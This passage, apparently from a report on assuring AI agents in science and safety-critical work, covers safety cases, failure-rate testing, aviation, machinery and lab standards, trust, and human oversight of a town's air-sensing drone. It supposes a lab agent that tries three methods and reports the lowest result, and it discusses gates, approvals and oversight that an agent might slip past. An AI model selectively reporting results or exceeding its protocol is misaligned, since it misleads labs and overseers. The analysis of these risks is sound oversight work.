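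Reference measurements are scarce as well. Perseverance carries calibration targets, so the team can check whether its laser instrument still gives the right reading for a known material. But nobody can take a Martian rock to a laboratory to check a particular AEGIS result. Comparing AEGIS targets with human-chosen ones doesn't provide an independent check, because the same instrument measures both.

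The places an agent chose not to measure are the hardest part of a field record to check. AEGIS's navigation image shows the rocks it rejected as well as the one it chose, so the team could reconstruct what went wrong in the glare. The town's drone has no such image because it measures the air only where it flies. Its log could still list every site it considered and why it rejected each one. The town could then send the reference van to a few of the rejected sites, chosen at random.

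## What regulators, standards and users ask for

Operators mostly decide for themselves what to publish about their systems' errors, but regulators and customers can require evidence before they let a system run. Aviation regulators have done the most detailed work on what evidence to require for software that learns from data, but Europe's new aviation rules were still proposals in December 2026.

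### What a certificate covers

A certificate or permit applies to a stated system in stated conditions. One for the town's drone might name the airframe, the software version and the command gate's settings, and allow flights within 500 meters of the school in winds of up to 8 meters per second. If the supplier installs a new model, or the town sends the drone to the harbor, the old evidence may no longer apply. (In Europe, a small survey drone is more likely to need an authorization based on a risk assessment than a full certificate, but an authorization has limits of the same kind.)

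Engineers call the stated conditions the operational domain. The European Union's aviation safety agency, in a summary for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026), suggests asking developers where this domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal as well as normal conditions.

Developers often present their evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Suppose the town claims that its drone will stay out of the hospital helipad's approach path. That depends on at least four smaller claims:

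| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The gate refuses every path that crosses the forbidden zone | Code review, and tests with forbidden paths |
| The gate knows the drone's position to within 20 meters | Flights among the buildings near the school, tracked from the ground |
| The drone follows an accepted path in the permitted winds | Flight tests at the wind limit |
| The zone in the gate's settings matches the real approach path | A dated check against the hospital's map |

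Testing the gate alone would support only the first claim. If satellite signals bounce off buildings and shift the drone's recorded position by 60 meters, the second claim is false, and the gate may accept a path that crosses the zone.

A safety case can give false comfort. In 2006, not long after engineers finished the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have found the fire risk. The people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

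### Three million hours without a failure

Testing alone can't support a claim that failures are very rare. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

This is the same rule of three that applies to random audits, with hours in place of checks. Showing a limit of one failure per million hours requires three million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one drone flying day and night. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying two hours a day, would need 41 years. A single failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. For large airliners, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that in the same way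 would take three billion hours.

The hours are also evidence only about the model version that flew them. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) points out that AI models, prompts and tools change within days or weeks, while robots and vehicles can stay in service for decades. If the supplier replaces the drones' model every six months, the fleet of 100 logs about 36,500 hours with each version. Even with no failures, that supports only the claim that the version's failure rate is below about one per 12,000 hours, however many years the program runs. The supplier can argue that an update changed too little to matter, but would need separate evidence for that.

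Developers can reduce the testing they need by combining protections. Suppose the agent proposes a path through the forbidden zone less than once per 1,000 hours, and the gate misses fewer than one in 1,000 such paths. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone enters the zone less than once per million hours. Developers could establish both limits together with 95 percent confidence if the agent flew about 3,700 hours without proposing a forbidden path and the gate caught all of about 3,700 forbidden paths in testing.

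That is far less than three million hours, but the calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent of the drone's. Suppose 1 percent of the forbidden proposals occur because the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong, and the gate uses the same estimate. The gate will miss all of these, so the drone could enter the zone about 11 times as often as the calculation suggests. A bench test that gives the gate correct positions would not reveal the problem.

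### Aviation rules for software that learns

Engineers normally gain confidence in flight software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement and measuring how much of the code their tests have run. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American certification by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this works badly for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input also uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100 percent coverage in the software sense.

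EASA uses learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. They must document where the data came from and test the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions. One objective is to quantify bounds on how well the model's performance carries over to new inputs.

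Such a bound usually describes average performance when each kind of input comes up about as often as it did in the test data. A sensing agent can change those frequencies without leaving its operational domain. In the earlier example, calm sites and plumes were both inside the drone's permitted area, but coverage fell from 90.5 to 59 percent when the agent spent most of its time in plumes. A safety case for such an agent would therefore have to limit how often each kind of site comes up or show adequate performance at each kind separately. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component.

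According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and will exclude the two highest levels of criticality. The approved model stays fixed. If developers change the computer or software that runs it, they must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat. A language model that its provider updates remotely would not fit these rules.

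The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general rules. One project involved a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins described the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed with Collins on what evidence would show compliance. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function has a low criticality level, so the agreement is a poor guide to how the FAA would treat an agent that sends commands.

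EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA's page for the proposal, it responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them under human oversight. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it leaves for later both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The town's agent uses a generative language model, so the proposal wouldn't cover it even if the officer watched every flight.

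Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Such automation is closer to a sensing agent, but the guidance is for discussion and is not yet a rule.

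The standard that would set out the development process is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together, so it has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a complex function to a simpler backup. Developers can concentrate their evidence on the monitor and the backup, so the complex function's confidence estimates matter much less than uncertainty in the monitor's own inputs. If a drone's position could be off by 20 meters, for example, the monitor has to switch to the backup at least 20 meters earlier.

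EASA's *CoDANN II*, an older research report with the company Daedalean, covers both uncertainty estimation and its validation in a chapter on safety assessment. An aircraft can use an uncertainty estimate to determine when to stop relying on a network, but the developer then has to prove that the estimate is high when the network is wrong. EASA's summary offers a simpler option for AI tools that support people's work, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A tool's own report of high confidence doesn't meet that condition.

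### Cars, factories and machinery

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, one on faults in electronic systems and one on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue that it meets the requirements, and keep monitoring it after release. An uncertainty estimate can support the argument that the component meets its requirements. For example, if a car slows down when it can't tell what an object is, the developer could show how often it slows down soon enough.

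ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI in functional safety, is more general and contains advice instead of requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Developers can apply existing safety standards in full.
- Existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can close the gap.
- No known set of methods provides enough assurance.

A language model with direct control of a drone would probably belong in the last class, and a calibrated confidence score wouldn't be enough to move it to another class. The committee then began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn this advice into requirements.

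In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control equipment in facilities such as power plants and waterworks. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions. Under this approach, an operator can use a stated uncertainty to decide when to look more closely or take over.

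The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is stricter about actions. If a machine's behavior can evolve on its own, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time. An engineer might use the error band for a robot arm's position to decide how far inside the boundary the arm should stop. But the arm may not cross the boundary, even if its software calculates a 99 percent probability that nobody is on the other side.

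The regulation doesn't cover aircraft, or machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. It would probably cover a robot arm sold to many laboratories, but might not cover a one-off microscope rig.

In June 2026, the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the act will no longer apply directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation.

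The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure and in products among the act's high-risk uses. The requirements for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Suppliers will have to state accuracy levels in the instructions, and measured coverage could help support those figures. The act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and a drone that only maps air pollution would probably not count as high-risk.

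### When the agent picks the laboratory's method

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that testing and calibration laboratories must meet for accreditation, the formal recognition that they are competent to do particular work. Unlike the safety documents, it makes an uncertainty statement a routine part of the work. Calibration laboratories must evaluate the uncertainty of every calibration. Testing laboratories must also evaluate uncertainty, and must report it when it affects the validity or use of a result or whether a sample meets a limit, or when the customer asks. The evaluation must cover every significant source of uncertainty, including any from sampling.

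The current edition dates from 2017 and assumes that the laboratory knows which method it is using. The laboratory must validate any method it develops or uses outside the method's intended scope. It must also authorize the staff who modify methods and report results, and recheck its software after changes. If an agent picks the method, the laboratory is still responsible for all of this.

Choosing from a fixed list of validated methods need not cause trouble if the agent decides before it sees any results. Suppose a laboratory can measure lead in soil in three ways, each with a standard uncertainty of 4 units. The legal limit is 100 and a sample's true value is 104. (These numbers are invented.) If the errors are normally distributed, any one method has a 16 percent chance of giving a result below the limit. If the agent tries all three and reports the lowest result, and the errors are independent,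 the chance is

1 − 0.84³ ≈ 0.41

or about 40 percent without rounding. Each method's stated uncertainty is correct, but the report passes the sample more than twice as often as it should. The laboratory would have to treat the agent's rule for choosing and the three methods as one procedure, and validate that procedure on samples with known lead content.

An agent that writes new analysis code for each sample is harder to accommodate, because each version of the code may count as a new method. Agents in the Zeiss tests did this when they counted defects in the plastic cube. A laboratory could still let the agent propose new code, but should validate and freeze that code before using it on a customer's sample.

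Most of the documents have no separate rule for an AI system's uncertainty estimates, so the last column of this table is partly interpretation.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | What an uncertainty estimate can support |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not binding | A claim about performance in the operational domain, if the developer validates the estimate |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Probably the same, once the text is final |
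| ASTM F3269 | Published; binding only where a regulator or contract requires it | The margin at which a monitor takes over |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; voluntary unless a contract requires it | The argument that a vehicle responds safely when it is unsure |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice only | One part of a wider safety argument |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Advice only | A warning to the operator |
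| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | The size of a safety margin |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The accuracy that a supplier declares |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Required for accreditation | The quality of a reported measurement |

### What 17 scientists want to check

Safety regulators mainly want to know whether a system could hurt someone. Scientists also want to know how an agent reached its result. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences, and its *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

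Several of the scientists check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about confident answers with subtle errors and about tools that find only studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and what information it accessed. For the town, the closest equivalents are the sites the drone rejected, the survey plan it followed, and its log of commands, none of which would appear in a report that gave only a correct reading and a valid error band.

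Ai2 proposes tests based on the interviews but has not yet developed them with scientists. One would check whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence, and another whether it opens files outside its permitted scope. Ai2 also mentions laboratory protocols, where researchers need confidence that an agent respects temperature limits and accounts for toxic materials. A command gate could enforce the temperature limits if someone has entered them correctly.

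The scientists disagreed about what to keep under human control. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw it as useful for writing routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to students later. A task may therefore be suitable for an agent in one laboratory but not in another, even if the agent does it equally well in both.

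Ai2's 17 interviews can reveal scientists' concerns but not how common they are. Even if Ai2 had chosen the scientists at random, there would be a 17 percent chance that none held a view shared by one scientist in ten. But it recruited US researchers through a network from its earlier survey work, and they may have been more interested in AI than most. Ai2 describes the study as exploratory and didn't test whether any agent met the scientists' demands.

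Records of behavior cover more people but leave out their reasons. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for the output to be clarified, checked or revised. They may have checked other answers without telling the chatbot, for example by comparing them with a paper or a measurement.

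### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so one can change without the other. Suppose the town's officer checks ten of the drone's reports in a dry September, finds them all correct and stops checking. In November, when the sensor is damp on three mornings in five, only 65 percent of the reports are right, as in the earlier example. The officer still trusts the drone as much as before, though it has become less trustworthy. A town can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an agent that is usually right because of one memorable error.

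*Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) reviews research on both ideas in the environmental sciences, where forecasters and other users rely on AI in changing conditions. It finds that researchers still use the terms ambiguously and that their measures have weaknesses, partly because studies pay uneven attention to context and to how trust changes over time. A questionnaire given only once cannot detect such changes. The review recommends involving users in development, which it suggests may help reconcile fixed performance standards with trust that depends on the situation.

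Features that encourage people to rely on an agent don't necessarily make it more reliable. In the user study in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists accepted an agent's help if they could see its sources, follow its plan and step in when they wanted to. Citations let readers check whether a source supports a claim. The drone's equivalent would be a link from each report to the raw reading. An officer could use the link to catch a misquoted number, but not to tell whether traffic or damp caused the reading of 58 micrograms.

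Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, similarly distinguish explanations that only rationalize a result from those that give people something to test. For example, before each measurement the diamond-sensor agent had to write down the signal it expected, so people could compare it with the measured one.

Public trust also depends on who runs the agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that trust is justified only where institutions are competent, transparent and accountable, and that better public communication cannot replace these qualities. By that standard, the town would do more to earn trust by publishing all its reference measurements, including those that contradict the drone's results, than by publishing a clearer map.

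### Graded autonomy and approvals nobody can check

Many of these proposals would give agents freedom in stages. The FAA plans to begin with narrow, less critical functions and expand as it gains experience. Al-Refai and colleagues want a framework for agents across industries, modeled on the graded certification that aviation and carmaking already use. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that the researcher Cong recommends adding one sentence to a laboratory agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The agent could then handle routine work freely.

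One argument for this is that people can't review everything. The chemistry agent in Toronto made 465 tool calls in one campaign. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken almost four hours. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in California works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a robot jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. People can keep up with a few such exceptions.

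The weakness of Cong's sentence is that the agent itself decides whether an action is in the protocol. A command gate outside the agent could enforce the same rule by blocking anything that isn't on a list.

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) questions whether science needs autonomous AI at all and objects to making humans verify its output. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* argues that keeping people present is less of a difficulty than keeping them meaningfully engaged with systems whose workings they can't see. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

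The objection is strongest when the person approving a request lacks the knowledge to judge it. The town's officer can see on a map that a proposed path crosses the helipad zone, but can't tell from the same screen whether the next seven sites will represent the neighborhood fairly or whether the sensor is dry. If one request in 200 is bad, an officer who approves every request unread will be right 99.5 percent of the time, and the approval log will look just like that of a careful officer who rarely finds anything wrong.

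Graded autonomy is therefore easier to defend when the grades depend on both what people can check and how much harm an action could do. The officer could approve changes to the flight area, a gate could enforce the height limit, and random reference measurements could test the readings. The officer would then not have to judge a choice by how reasonable the agent's explanation sounds.

The town can also measure how well the officer catches faulty flight requests. Airports test baggage screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. The town could mix 60 faulty requests into the normal ones over several months, with the gate set to block them even if the officer approves them. If the officer caught all 60, the town could be 95 percent confident that the officer misses fewer than about one in 20 faults of that kind.
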